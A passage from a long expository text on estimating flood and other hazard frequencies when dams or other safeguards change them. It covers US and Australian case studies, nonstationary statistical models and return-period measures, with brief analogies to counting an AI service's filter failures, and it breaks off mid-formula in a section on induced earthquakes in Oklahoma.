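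Real dams usually have a gentler climb because operators have some warning of an incoming flood. Ergish also calculated the best case, in which operators have a perfect forecast and save their storage for the flood's peak. In the example above, they could then cut any two-day flood by 700, reducing the 1-in-200 flow from 1,460 to 760. Ergish expects actual dams to fall between these two cases.

The shape of the flood also makes a large difference. With perfect forecasts, Ergish's miniature model reservoir cut the peak by 161 cubic feet per second when the flood arrived abruptly and then receded, but by only 14 when the flood had a long, broad peak. A response curve based on peak flow alone would give the same result for both floods if their peaks were equal.

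Peak flow also leaves out some of the dam's benefit. In the example, the 1-in-200 flood takes about 44 hours to fill the reservoir, so the town gets the full flow for only the last four hours and has almost two extra days to evacuate.

### What the US guideline covers

USGS's *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency (Bulletin 17C)* (2019) gives the standard federal method for fitting a flood distribution to gauge records of at least ten years. The method doesn't cover rivers whose floods have changed appreciably because of reservoirs, changes in the surrounding land or other nonstationarity, or cases where engineers must allow for a dam failure. Engineers can therefore use it for the unregulated record, but not for the regulated curve below a large dam.

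Engineers rely partly on judgement to decide whether a reservoir's effect is appreciable. USGS's *Effects of Impoundments on Selected Flood-Frequency and Daily Mean Streamflow Characteristics* (2023) cites a 1962 rule of thumb for humid parts of the United States. Under this rule, upstream reservoirs generally change peak flows by less than 10 percent if they have less than 103 acre-feet of usable storage per square mile of catchment.

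USGS hydrologists sometimes apply the Bulletin 17C method to rivers with more storage than this. They first consider how strongly the dams control the river, how long the pattern of regulation has been stable, and whether the log-Pearson curve fits the peaks. They also take the skew from the gauge's own record, because the regional averages they would otherwise use come from unregulated rivers.

When the flood record after a dam is short, engineers cannot solve the problem by combining it with the record from before the dam. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, in *EM 1110-2-1417* (1994), instructs engineers not to mix flows from before and after upstream development. Statisticians can instead fit a model whose parameters change over time, but they still need evidence of how the dam changed the floods.

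### Adding stored water back on the American River

The American River meets the Sacramento River at Sacramento, California, where floods threatened more than 400,000 people and $40 billion in property in the late 1990s. Folsom Dam, completed in 1956, holds back part of the flow upstream, and levees protect much of the city. According to the National Research Council's *Improving American River Flood Frequency Analyses* (1999), the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers revised its estimate of the river's floods in 1998, after major floods in 1986 and 1997.

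The Corps reconstructed the unregulated flow by adding the daily change in Folsom Lake's storage to the daily flow at a gauge downstream of the dam. If the gauge averaged 100,000 cubic feet per second on a day when the lake's storage grew by 60,000 cubic feet per second, the unregulated flow would be 160,000. The Corps then added the change in storage at the main reservoirs further upstream, shifted by one day to allow for the water's travel time. It used flows over several days because Folsom can store enough water that a flood's volume matters more than its peak.

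On this basis, the 1986 flood averaged 166,000 cubic feet per second over its three highest days and the 1997 flood averaged 164,250. Two floods of this size within 11 years made large floods look more likely. The Corps put the 100-year three-day flow at 215,000 and the 200-year flow at 278,000. The levees no longer met federal criteria for protecting the city against a 100-year flood. The Federal Emergency Management Agency issued new floodplain maps and enforced building restrictions, though it waived the usual increases in insurance rates.

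The levees lost their 100-year standing because of a new estimate of how much water would arrive. This can happen to any safeguard with a fixed capacity, even if it works as well as before.

A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined the Corps's figures. The committee added historical evidence from 1848 onwards, including a large flood in 1862, and estimated the 100-year flow at 185,000, with 90 percent confidence limits of 131,000 and 257,000. The Corps's figure of 215,000 was well within that range. The committee found about equal evidence for and against counting the areas behind the levees as part of the 100-year floodplain.

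This uncertainty arose mainly because even a century of records contains too few large floods to estimate the 1 percent flow precisely. Reconstructing the flows added little to it. The committee judged the three-day record accurate and found that the larger number of big floods since 1950 was not an artefact of the calculations. The committee also thought the true uncertainty was greater than its confidence limits indicated, because the climate might have shifted. Extending the record further back would add decades in which the risk may have been different.

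A dam can magnify uncertainty of this kind. In the example of the reservoir that fills up, an engineer might not know whether the 100-year inflow is 1,300 or 1,450 cubic metres per second, a difference of about 12 percent. The flow reaching the town would be 700 in the first case and 1,450 in the second. Uncertainty about smaller floods matters much less, because the dam releases 700 whether the inflow is 800 or 1,200.

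The committee thought the decision should also depend on the consequences of being wrong. Unnecessary building restrictions would be a nuisance, while wrongly removing areas from the floodplain could delay better defences and lead to a catastrophe. It therefore urged the authorities to plan for a significant risk of flooding, even though its own estimate was lower than the Corps's.

### Eighteen rivers with dams and eighteen without

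Engineers can also measure a dam's effect by comparing flood records from before and after it opened. USGS did this at 18 gauges in Georgia, South Carolina and North Carolina that each had at least 30 years of records from both periods. The 1 percent flood fell by a median of 32.4 percent.

Some of that fall might have happened without the dams. To find out how much flood estimates change on their own, the researchers took 18 gauges on undammed rivers, split each record in half and compared the halves. The estimate of the 1 percent flood was lower in the second half by a median of 7.4 percent. The fall on the dammed rivers was 25 percentage points larger, so the dams probably account for most of it.

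This correction is rough. It assumes that, without the dams, flood estimates for the dammed rivers would have changed by about as much as those for the undammed rivers. But the periods before and after the dams were built don't match the two halves of the undammed records, and the dammed rivers weren't chosen at random. The comparison does rule out the simplest alternative, that flood estimates fell by a third everywhere in the region.

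Changes on individual undammed rivers ranged from a fall of 48.1 percent to a rise of 57.0 percent, so a 32 percent fall at a single dammed gauge would be weak evidence that the dam had worked. The dammed gauges as a group provide stronger evidence, because the 10 percent flood fell at all 18 of them and the 1 percent flood fell at 16.

At the other two, the 1 percent estimate rose by up to 22.4 percent. One is on the Neuse River near Goldsboro, North Carolina, where Hurricane Matthew produced the highest flow on record in 2016. The other is on the Cape Fear River near Tarheel, where Hurricane Florence in 2018 and Matthew produced the two highest flows on record. All three peaks came after the dams were built, and a few extreme flows can strongly affect a curve fitted to several decades of data.

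Without the dams, the hurricanes might have caused even higher flows at these gauges, so the rise doesn't mean that the dams made floods worse. The before-and-after comparison can't settle this, because the earlier period may have had no comparable storm. An unregulated record could settle it, because it would estimate the flows from the same hurricanes without the dams.

The median fall was 28.9 percent for the 10-year flood, 32.4 percent for the 100-year flood and 31.1 percent for the 500-year flood. USGS got these figures by fitting smooth log-Pearson curves to each period. Few of the records are long enough to contain a 100-year flood, let alone a 500-year one, so the curves largely extrapolate from smaller floods. If a dam greatly reduces common floods but fills up in rare ones, this method can easily miss the loss of protection. The figures are therefore good evidence about ordinary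 floods, but only weak evidence against the idea that dams give less protection against larger ones.

### Brisbane's changing 100-year flood

Wivenhoe Dam, completed in 1985, stands upstream of Brisbane, Australia. Together with the older Somerset Dam, it controls about half the catchment of the Brisbane River. Its operators use 37 percent of its total storage for water supply and keep the other 63 percent free for floodwater.

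Estimates of Brisbane's 1-in-100 flood changed repeatedly after the dam was planned. The figures up to 1999 come from *Brisbane River Flood Levels* (2004), an investigation by Queensland's anti-corruption body, the Crime and Misconduct Commission. The 2017 figures come from *BRCFS Technical Summary Report* (Syme, Barton and colleagues, 2017), a study for the state government. Levels are in metres above Australia's standard height datum, which is close to mean sea level.

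| Date of study | 1-in-100 flow in central Brisbane (m³/s) | Flood level (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 6,800 | 3.8 |
| 1992 | 9,380 | not given |
| 1998 | 9,560 | 5.7 |
| June 1999 | 8,600 | 5.0 |
| December 1999 | about 8,000 | 4.7 |
| 2017 | 9,200 | 4.5 |

Brisbane City Council based its rules for new buildings on the 1984 estimate. In 1998, consultants estimated a level 1.9 metres higher, and the council asked Russell Mein, a hydrologist at Monash University, to review their work. Mein approved of the general method but found that the estimate based on rainfall did not match the one based on past floods. Several cautious assumptions had probably made the new figure too high.

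The council's engineers revised the study in June 1999 and still found that flood levels were one to almost three metres above those in the building rules. The manager responsible for waterways thought the revision hadn't dealt with all of Mein's criticisms and had it marked as a draft. The engineer in charge of the revision disagreed. The council did not publish the report while it waited for further rainfall research, and the public learned of it only when the Courier-Mail newspaper printed it in 2003. The commission found no official misconduct but criticised the council's record-keeping.

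Much of the technical dispute was about how to convert rainfall at individual points into rainfall over a catchment of nearly 14,000 square kilometres. The manager also questioned whether the consultants had properly allowed for the dam. A response curve depends on both the rainfall conversion and the allowance for the dam, and Brisbane had too few floods after 1985 to show which estimate was closest.

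### Two floods in one week

*The 2011 Brisbane Floods* (van den Honert and McAneney, 2011) quotes an account of the large flood of January 2011 by Seqwater, the dams' operator. According to Seqwater, two separate peaks flowed into Wivenhoe, each similar to the inflow in the disastrous flood of 1974. The dams held back enough of the first to prevent damage in the city, but it filled much of their flood storage. The second arrived before the operators could empty that space, so they had to release more water to protect the dams. Seqwater was describing its own decisions, which a public inquiry later examined.

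The catchment received an average of 286 millimetres of rain over three days, less than the 349 millimetres in 1974. But this time the second peak arrived when the reservoir was already partly full. A model that started each flood with all the flood storage empty and tested the dams against one 1974-sized peak would have shown that they could cope. The council had once approached the problem in roughly this way, since it appears to have chosen the 1974 flood, adjusted for the new dam, as its planning standard.

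Syme and colleagues estimated that the 1-in-100 level in central Brisbane is up to 20 centimetres above the level of the 2011 flood. This implies that the river reached about 4.3 to 4.5 metres in 2011, at least half a metre above the 1984 estimate of the 1-in-100 level. One flood isn't enough to show that an estimate was wrong, but the 2017 study, using much more evidence, also put the 1-in-100 level 0.7 metres above the 1984 estimate.

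### Simulating Brisbane with and without its dams

An inquiry into the 2011 flood recommended a new study of the whole catchment. The engineers had about 30 years of river records from after Wivenhoe Dam opened, but they decided not to fit a curve to them. Diermanse (2015), in *Reconciled and Recommended Flood Frequency Estimates Report*, explains that the record was short, that it included both major floods and the longest drought in Brisbane's recorded history, and that the flows depended on how people had operated the dams. No known statistical distribution fitted the peaks.

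The engineers instead used Monte Carlo simulation, generating many artificial floods by randomly combining the amount and pattern of rain, how dry the ground was, how full the reservoirs were and the height of the tide. A computer model converted the rain into river flow and simulated how the dams would operate under a simplified version of their rules. The team generated 11,340 of these floods to study flood levels.

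Simulating many storms and starting conditions avoids the assumption that floods of equal size always produce equal outflows. The chance that the flow below the dam exceeds some level *r* is the share of simulated combinations of storm and starting conditions in which it does, with each combination weighted by its probability. The calculation includes moderate storms that arrive when the reservoir is full and severe storms that arrive when it is empty. Long storms mattered more with the dams in place. In many cases, the highest 1-in-100 flow came from storms lasting 120 hours, which have more time to fill the reservoirs.

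Before relying on the simulations for sites below the dams, the team ran them without the dams so it could compare the results with curves fitted to long flood records. The two agreed reasonably well at most sites. At a few tributary sites the simulated floods were too small, and Diermanse added corrections while acknowledging that their size was somewhat arbitrary. The team then ran the same artificial storms with the dams included.

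| Chance in a year | Savages Crossing: no dams | With dams | Cut | Brisbane: no dams | With dams | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5,200 | 2,100 | 60% | 6,200 | 3,300 | 47% |
| 1 in 50 | 11,600 | 5,800 | 50% | 11,800 | 7,100 | 40% |
| 1 in 100 | 14,300 | 8,500 | 41% | 13,900 | 9,900 | 29% |
| 1 in 200 | 16,600 | 11,800 | 29% | 16,300 | 12,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 21,500 | 17,500 | 19% | 22,000 | 17,500 | 20% |
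| 1 in 10,000 | 32,600 | 29,000 | 11% | 34,600 | 27,600 | 20% |

These peak flows, in cubic metres per second, come from Syme and colleagues. The with-dams figure for Brisbane, 9,900, is slightly higher than the earlier table's 9,200, which comes from the study's more detailed model of the river channel. Savages Crossing is the study's nearest site downstream of Wivenhoe.

Syme and colleagues report that Wivenhoe Dam cuts the 1-in-100 flow downstream by 29 to 42 percent. In the paired flows, the cut shrinks with distance from the dam, from 41 percent at Savages Crossing to 29 percent in the city, because rain that falls between the dam and the city never passes through the reservoir. For the same reason, the effect varies from storm to storm, depending on whether the rain falls above or below the dam.

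The dams' percentage reduction also shrinks as floods get larger, from 60 percent to 11 percent at Savages Crossing. If a forecaster saw the 60 percent reduction in the 1-in-10 flood there and applied it to the 1-in-1,000 flood, the forecast would be about 8,700 cubic metres per second, half the simulated 17,500. Only the smaller reduction in extreme floods matters to a town deciding how to survive one, but 30 years of observations would mostly show the larger reduction in common floods.

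With the dams in place, the flow at Wivenhoe climbs steeply between the 1-in-20 and the 1-in-100 flood, as expected from the simple reservoir example. It almost quadruples, from 1,700 to 6,300, whereas without the dams it rises by 65 percent, from 6,800 to 11,200.

A small reduction in the size of floods can make a flood of a given size much rarer. In Brisbane without dams, a flow of 13,900 has a 1 in 100 chance each year. With the dams, interpolating between the published figures gives that flow a chance of about 1 in 360. The chance of a flow of 22,000 falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,200. The dams make both floods less than a third as frequent, although they reduce the 1-in-100 flow by 29 percent and the 1-in-1,000 flow by only 20 percent. Forecasters have to specify whether they are estimating the size of a flood with a given probability or the probability of a flood of a given size.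 Neither estimate accounts for any new building that the dams may encourage on the floodplain.

The team had about 30 years of flow records, so it could check only a small part of the simulated with-dams curve, up to about the 1-in-30 flood. The simulations matched the records reasonably well for floods rarer than 1 in 10 but less well for more common ones, for which the team used the gauge records instead. Estimates for floods rarer than 1 in 30 depend on the model of the storms and the dams.

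The model is least reliable for the largest floods. The team calibrated it only on floods up to 16,000 cubic metres per second in the lower river. Wivenhoe can release at most 28,000, and a flood that required more would flow over the top of the dam. The simulations assume that the dam would survive, and Syme and colleagues warn that this assumption is not cautious. If the dam failed, its stored water would add to the flood, and the flow downstream could be higher than without the dam.

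## How is a hazard estimated while it is changing?

The Brisbane engineers could estimate floods with and without the dams because they had a physical model of the storms and the reservoirs. Many forecasters have only a record of past events, measurements of a few conditions that changed, and the date someone introduced a safeguard. They can still fit a statistical model if they let its parameters change too. Some of these models describe how often events happen, and others how large they are.

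### Counting events when the rate changes

The usual model for counts is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently of one another at an average rate λ. If the rate changes over time, a common form is:

λ(t) = exp(a + b·x(t) + c·1[t ≥ τ])

Here x(t) is a driver, meaning a measured quantity that affects the rate, such as rainfall or traffic. The safeguard starts at date τ, and the term 1[t ≥ τ] equals 0 before that date and 1 from then on. Before the safeguard, the rate is e^a when x is zero. Each extra unit of x multiplies the rate by e^b. The safeguard multiplies it by e^c, so e^c is 0.5 if the safeguard halves the rate.

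In the earlier example, an AI service's filter cut failures from 1,000 to 125 a month at 2 million sessions. If traffic doubles to 4 million sessions when the filter goes in, failures fall only to 250, and comparing totals gives a reduction of 75 percent. If the forecaster instead uses the logarithm of the number of sessions as the driver and sets b to 1, so that failures grow in proportion to sessions, the model gives an e^c of 0.125, which corresponds to the correct reduction of 87.5 percent.

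This works only if the forecaster knows b or can estimate it from other periods. If the driver changes only once, on the day the safeguard starts, the forecaster can't tell from the record whether the driver or the safeguard changed the rate. This problem arises when a developer releases a new AI model and a new filter on the same day.

Even without a driver, the estimate can be very uncertain. Suppose a system has 40 failures in the ten years before a safeguard and 10 in the five years after it. The rate falls from 4 a year to 2, so the best estimate of e^c is 0.5. The standard error of c is √(1/40 + 1/10), or about 0.35, which gives a 95 percent range for e^c of 0.25 to 1.0. The safeguard may therefore have removed anywhere from three quarters of the failures to almost none. Knowing the old rate exactly would narrow the range only to between 0.27 and 0.93, because most of the uncertainty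 comes from having just ten later failures. More effective safeguards take longer to measure precisely because failures accumulate more slowly.

These ranges also assume that failures are independent. If someone publishes a jailbreak and 50 people use it the same day, the count will vary much more than it would under a Poisson process, so the true range will be wider. Analysts can allow for this by counting each cluster as one event or by using a distribution with a larger variance.

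### Thirty years at a changing rate

To convert a changing rate into a probability, divide the period into short intervals of length Δt. The chance of no event in an interval is about 1 − λ(t)Δt. Multiplying these chances together and making the intervals ever shorter gives exp(−∫λ(t)dt) as the chance of no event in the whole period. The chance of at least one event is therefore:

1 − exp(−∫λ(t)dt)

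The integral is the expected number of events. Medical researchers use the same formula for patients' survival, and reliability engineers use it for the life of components. Read and Vogel (2016), in *Hazard function theory for nonstationary natural hazards*, applied it to floods, earthquakes and other hazards whose yearly probability changes.

The table shows what happens over 30 years if an event's rate starts at 0.01 a year and a safeguard halves it. In the cases where the rate grows, it rises by 4 percent at the start of each new year.

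| Rate per year | Expected events in 30 years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 0.300 | 25.9% |
| 0.005 throughout | 0.150 | 13.9% |
| 0.005, growing 4% a year | 0.280 | 24.5% |
| 0.01, growing 4% a year | 0.561 | 42.9% |

If the halving lasts, the safeguard cuts the 30-year risk by almost half. But if the rate grows by 4 percent a year after the halving, it passes its old level in the 19th year and reaches 0.0156 in the 30th. The 30-year risk is then only 1.4 percentage points lower than at the original constant rate.

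How much the safeguard achieved depends on why the rate grew. If the rate would have grown anyway, the result should be compared with the last row, and the safeguard reduced the risk from 42.9 to 24.5 percent. If the safeguard caused the growth, perhaps by encouraging people to build on a floodplain, the result should be compared with the first row, and the safeguard achieved very little. The two cases can't be told apart from the record after the safeguard, because it looks the same in both.

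Growth of this kind is also hard to detect early. If 1,000 separate sites all followed the third row, they would have about 60 events in the first ten years, with 27 in the first five and 33 in the next five. The difference of six is smaller than its standard deviation of about eight, so it could easily be chance. A forecaster who saw no significant trend and assumed a constant rate would put the 30-year risk at about 16 or 17 percent instead of 24.5 percent.

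### When nobody knows the date of the change

Operators usually know when they turned on a filter or closed a dam's gates. If the date is unknown, analysts can look for a change point, a date when the parameters of the process shift. They try each possible date, fit one rate before it and another after it, and keep the date that gives the best fit.

Searching a record for the date when its rate changed tends to find changes that aren't there. Even at a constant rate, a record has quiet and busy stretches by chance, so at least one way of splitting it often looks convincing. A test with a 5 percent false alarm rate for a date chosen beforehand has a much higher rate when the analyst tries every date. One remedy is to run the same search on many simulated records with a constant rate and accept a change in the real record only if it is larger than nearly all the changes found in the simulated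 ones.

Berton and Rahmani (2025), in *Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions*, found that dividing US flood records at a single shift gave better estimates of moderate floods. Rare floods are harder to estimate this way because each part of the record covers fewer years than the whole.

If the date of the change is known, there is no need to search for it, but the formula may still be wrong to treat the change as a single step. A reservoir can take years to fill, and a company may introduce a filter for a tenth of its users at a time. For the filter, the share of traffic that passes through it is a better driver than a variable that switches from 0 to 1.

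### Letting the size of events change

For the largest event in each year, hydrologists often use the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. It arises as the limiting distribution for the maximum of a large number of independent values, much as the normal distribution does for their sum. The chance that a year's maximum is no larger than *z* is:

G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

The location μ sets the general level of the maxima, and the scale σ sets how widely they vary. The shape ξ sets how quickly the chance of an extreme event falls as its size increases. Very large events remain fairly likely if ξ is positive, while a negative ξ means there is a largest possible event. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution used earlier for the town below the dam.

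The GEV distribution is also consistent with the Poisson model. Read and Vogel note that if large events arrive as a Poisson process and the amounts by which they exceed a high threshold follow a generalized Pareto distribution, the yearly maxima follow a GEV distribution. A forecaster can therefore model the number and size of events separately and then combine them.

To let the hazard change, the forecaster makes the parameters depend on time or a driver, for instance:

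μ(t) = μ₀ + μ₁x(t) and σ(t) = exp(σ₀ + σ₁x(t))

A computer then finds the coefficients that make the observed maxima most probable. Analysts usually keep ξ constant because even a fixed value is hard to estimate from a few decades of data. They compare models with a score such as the Akaike information criterion, which favors a close fit and penalizes each extra parameter.

The forecast depends heavily on which parameter the driver affects. A change in μ shifts the sizes of small and large events by the same amount, while a change in σ shifts the large ones further. A safeguard that stops common events but lets extreme ones through lowers μ and raises σ. If the forecaster lets only μ change, the model will overstate how well the safeguard protects against extreme events.

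### Reservoir storage as a driver

López and Francés (2013), in *Non-stationary flood frequency analysis in continental Spanish rivers*, studied yearly maximum flows at 20 gauges from 1950 to 2007. Twelve had dams upstream. To measure how strongly the dams could affect each gauge, the researchers calculated a reservoir index:

index = Σ (Aᵢ/A) × (Cᵢ/C)

For each reservoir *i*, Aᵢ is the area that drains into it and Cᵢ is the volume it can hold. A is the whole area that drains to the gauge, and C is the volume that flows past it in an average year. A single reservoir that collects water from 60 percent of the area and can hold half a year's flow has an index of 0.3. Each completed dam raises the index, so the model can account for decades of construction without a separate step for each one.

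López and Francés applied the same principle with lognormal and similar distributions instead of the GEV. At several gauges, the logarithm of the median flood depended on the reservoir index and on a measure of winter weather patterns over the Atlantic and Mediterranean. The reservoir index improved the model at six of the twelve dammed gauges. Those were the only six where it had reached 0.25, the researchers' threshold between mildly and strongly altered rivers.

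They then fitted models to the years up to 1990 and used them to predict 1991 to 2007 at two gauges. A model that depended only on time extended the decline of the previous two decades and predicted floods that were too small. The model with drivers did better, but it used the weather patterns that occurred after 1990, which nobody could have known in 1990. López and Francés acknowledge that not all of these patterns have long-term predictions. A planned dam is easier to include in a forecast because engineers know its capacity before they build it.

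*Nonlinear Filtering Effects of Reservoirs on Flood Frequency Curves* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined 388 river stations across the United States with at least ten years of data before the first dam and ten after the last. It excluded stations where average flow had changed by 20 percent or more, since something other than the dams might have been responsible. Its simpler index divides total upstream storage by the volume of a year's flow. The index ignores where the reservoirs are, so a large reservoir on a small tributary counts as much as an equally large one on the main river.

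The average yearly maximum changed significantly at 246 stations, falling at 232 and rising at 14. Twelve of those 14 were far downstream of the dams, where other tributaries add more water. In general, the average fell further as the index rose, until the fall levelled off at around 80 percent once the index reached about 1.

Flood variability followed a different pattern. Wang and colleagues measured it with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In their reservoir models, it rose as storage increased from zero, then dropped sharply once there was enough storage to control the largest floods. Results for one simulated river, with flows in cubic metres per second, show why.

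| Average time between such floods | No dam | Index 0.25 | Index 0.6 | Index 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 250 | 162 | 60 | 60 |
| 9 years | 316 | 285 | 200 | 60 |
| 73 years | 423 | 423 | 342 | 158 |

With an index of 0.25, the dam cuts the 2-year flood by 35 percent but doesn't reduce the 73-year flood. The coefficient of variation rises because the mean falls while the largest floods stay the same. With an index of 1.0, the dam cuts all three floods by more than 60 percent. Among the 123 stations where variability changed significantly, it rose at some and fell at others. The most detailed of the reservoir models came close to the observed change at 93 of them.

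These results show a weakness in the Spanish models. At all six gauges where the reservoir index mattered, López and Francés let it affect only a parameter that changes every flood by the same percentage. If dams reduced the median flood by 40 percent, the model would also reduce the 100-year flood by 40 percent. That may fit most of the record, which consists mainly of ordinary floods, but it probably overstates the protection against extreme floods wherever storage is modest. Letting the index also affect the scale parameter would help, but a smooth curve would still miss the sudden jump when a reservoir fills.

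### What happens to the return period

If an event has the same probability *p* every year, a planner can calculate the chance of it occurring within any number of years from its return period, 1/*p*, alone. *One hundred years of return period* (Volpi, Fiori and colleagues, 2015) traces the concept to 1914 and attributes its popularity to its ease of use.

Return periods can mislead even when the probability is constant. The average wait for a 100-year flood is 100 years, but about half of the waits are shorter than 69 years because a few very long ones raise the average.

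When the probability changes, 1/*p* is different each year. At one Spanish gauge, López and Francés used each winter's weather patterns to estimate that the flood with a 1 percent chance was 1,899 cubic metres per second in 1968 and 223 in 1988. A stationary model gave 989 for every year. An engineer could not use any one of these numbers alone to decide how high to build a bridge that must last 50 years.

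It is possible to keep the return period by defining it as the expected waiting time until the next event. Salas and Obeysekera (2014), in *Revisiting the Concepts of Return Period and Risk*, set out how to calculate both this and the risk over a project's life when the yearly probability varies. If p_t is the chance of an event in year *t*, the expected waiting time is:

1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) + …

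The sum covers all future years, so the average wait depends on what happens long after the period that matters to the planner. In the 30-year example, the constant rate of 0.01 gives an average wait of 100 years. If the safeguard halves the rate and it then grows by 4 percent a year forever, the average wait is about 47 years. If the growth stops after year 30, the average wait is about 75 years. The safeguard looks harmful in both cases when judged by average wait, even though it slightly lowers the chance of an event within 30 years.

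Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, proposed a measure that avoids this problem. The planner chooses the years during which a structure will be in use and an acceptable chance of failure over that whole period. The design life level is the size of event that has exactly this chance of being exceeded. For a structure in use from 2015 to 2064 and a 5 percent risk, it is the level *z* that solves:

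G₂₀₁₅(z) × G₂₀₁₆(z) × … × G₂₀₆₄(z) = 0.95

where each G is the GEV distribution for one year.

Their example is an imaginary dike meant to last 50 years. The distribution of the yearly highest water level has location and scale parameters that both start at 1 metre and grow by 2 millimetres a year, and a shape parameter of 0.1. The design life level, which water has a 5 percent chance of exceeding at some point in the 50 years, is 11.5 metres. The yearly chance of exceeding it rises from about 1 in 1,300 at the start to 1 in 780 at the end. An engineer who assumed that 2015 conditions would last would build the dike to only 10.9 metres, which raises the 50-year risk to about 6.5 percent.

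The expected wait for water above 11.5 metres is 251 years if the trend continues after 2064 and 788 years if it stops then. The risk of water that high during the dike's 50 years of use is 5 percent in both cases.

Rootzén and Katz also criticise another way of adapting the return period, which defines the 100-year level as the one that events will exceed once, on average, in the next 100 years. If the expected number of events is one, the chance of at least one is always about 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 percent. That may be acceptable for a flooded car park but not for a dam failure, and the definition does not let the planner choose a lower risk.

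A design life level limits the total risk over the period but allows some years to be more dangerous than others. For planners who care about the worst year, Rootzén and Katz suggest limiting the risk in each year. The dike would have to be 12.0 metres high to keep the yearly chance of flooding at or below 1 in 1,000 until 2064.

Read and Vogel (2015), in *Reliability, return periods, and risk under nonstationarity*, likewise recommend replacing the average return period with reliability, the chance that no event occurs during a stated period. In the 30-year example with growth, reliability is 75.5 percent. They prefer reliability even for stationary hazards, because a return period doesn't refer to any planning period.

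### The argument over stationarity

In 2008 Milly and colleagues declared in *Science* that stationarity was dead and "should not be revived". They wanted water managers to develop new methods because climate change and human activity were altering rivers. Rootzén and Katz cite a study by Vogel and colleagues in which the size of a flood of a given probability was growing by a factor of two to five or more per decade in many US regions. Land use, water use and climate could all have contributed, and Vogel and colleagues could not easily separate their effects.

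Koutsoyiannis and Montanari replied in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* (2015) that hydrologists were confusing change with nonstationarity. A stationary process can change a great deal. A river may have 20 wet years followed by 20 dry ones, even though the probabilities that govern these swings stay the same. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari would call a process nonstationary only if someone can predict the change from a known cause. Otherwise, they argue, forecasters should use a stationary model with enough variability to include such swings.

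The Spanish rivers illustrate their concern. In much of western Spain, floods grew from 1950 to 1970, shrank until about 1995 and then grew slightly at some gauges. Someone who fitted a straight line to the middle period would have predicted ever smaller floods and been wrong within a few years. Including the drivers in the model improved its description of the past, as supporters of nonstationary models would expect. But if nobody can predict the winter weather patterns decades ahead, a long-term forecast has to average over them, which gives a stationary forecast again.

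Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, made a more practical objection. A model that lets the hazard change has more parameters to estimate from the same limited record, which adds uncertainty. With this uncertainty added to ordinary sampling error, the model may be no more useful than a stationary one.

Fitting a trend where none exists can make a forecast much less precise. Suppose an analyst has 30 yearly values that scatter randomly around a constant average. The best forecast for any future year is the average. If the analyst instead fits a straight line and extends it 30 years into the future, the standard error of the forecast is about five times as large. The error grows with distance because a small mistake in the slope adds up each year.

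Rootzén and Katz report similar difficulties with real data, although they support nonstationary methods. They fitted a GEV model with a declining location parameter to 75 years of winter rainfall at Manjimup in Western Australia. They estimated the daily rainfall with a 5 percent chance of being exceeded between 2011 and 2060 at 121 millimetres, with a standard error of 36 millimetres. The standard error accounts for uncertainty in the coefficients but not for the possibility that the trend is not linear.

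Trends that look alike in the record can diverge later. A rate that starts at 0.005 and grows by 4 percent a year reaches 0.0074 after ten years, while one that starts at the same level and gains 0.0002 each year reaches 0.0070. No realistic amount of data on rare events would distinguish the two at that point, but after 60 years the rates are 0.053 and 0.017.

Ignoring a real change also adds error, so extra parameters are sometimes justified. Suppose a system has averaged one failure a year for so long that engineers know the rate exactly. After installing a safeguard, they can keep the old estimate or make a new one using only later failures. The old estimate has no sampling noise, but it is biased if the safeguard works. The new one avoids that bias but is noisy until enough data accumulate. If the safeguard halves the rate, the new estimate has the smaller typical error after more than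 two years of data. If it lowers the rate by only 10 percent, that takes more than 90 years.

The critics are therefore probably right about slow trends that analysts find by searching short records, but their objection is much weaker when a change is large and sudden and has a known cause.

### When a known cause justifies a changing model

A dam is a good reason to change a flood model because engineers know when it opened and can calculate its effect instead of estimating it from a few floods. Including the dam therefore adds much less uncertainty than fitting a trend to the flood record.

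Even Koutsoyiannis and Montanari accept that causes like this matter. They recommend adjusting past observations to represent future conditions and then fitting a stationary model to the adjusted record. For a dam, this means estimating how large each past flood would have been if the dam had already existed. *Reservoir management alters flood frequency at the regional scale* (2017), a summary of the 388-station study from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, suggests analysing the records from before and after a dam separately, each as a stationary series. Both approaches treat the dam as a move from one stable state to another, so neither requires a trend that continues into the future.

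That is reasonable if the new state lasts. But silt gradually reduces a reservoir's capacity, and operators may decide to keep more water for dry years. Each of these changes would need its own driver, such as the measured capacity or the permitted water level. Such drivers are more reliable than a time trend, because the trend continues even after its cause has stopped.

An operator may know exactly when a new AI filter started but not what effect it will have, because that depends on how attackers respond over the following months. The start date justifies letting the estimated rate change then, but not assuming that the new rate will stay constant or that an early decline will continue.

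Rootzén and Katz offer no general rule for choosing between plausible models of the future. They suggest varying the assumptions to see how much the result changes, and accepting less risk in the design when it changes a lot. They also advise engineers to plan from the start for later modifications, so that a dike can be raised if the water rises faster than expected.

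## Can an intervention's effect on a hazard be forecast in advance?

An engineer who plans to raise a dike or change a dam's operating rules needs a conditional forecast, which applies only if people take a stated action. Man-made earthquakes are a good test of such forecasts. In Oklahoma, companies reported how much wastewater they pumped underground, regulators ordered them to pump less, and earthquakes were frequent enough to check a prediction within a year or two.

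### How injected water makes a fault slip

Oil wells in Oklahoma bring up about ten gallons of salt water with each gallon of oil, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Plugged Wells and Reduced Injection Lower Induced Earthquake Rates in Oklahoma* (2024). Companies injected much of this water into the Arbuckle Group, a layer of porous rock about two kilometres down that lies on hard crystalline rock called the basement. From 1961 to 2008 the state averaged about two earthquakes a year of magnitude 3 or more, which people often feel. *Oklahoma's coordinated response to more than a decade of elevated seismicity* (Murray, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) reports 901 such earthquakes in 2015.

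Most of these earthquakes began on old faults in the basement. The surrounding rock clamps the two sides of a fault together, and friction stops them from sliding. The fault slips when:

τ > μ(σ − P)

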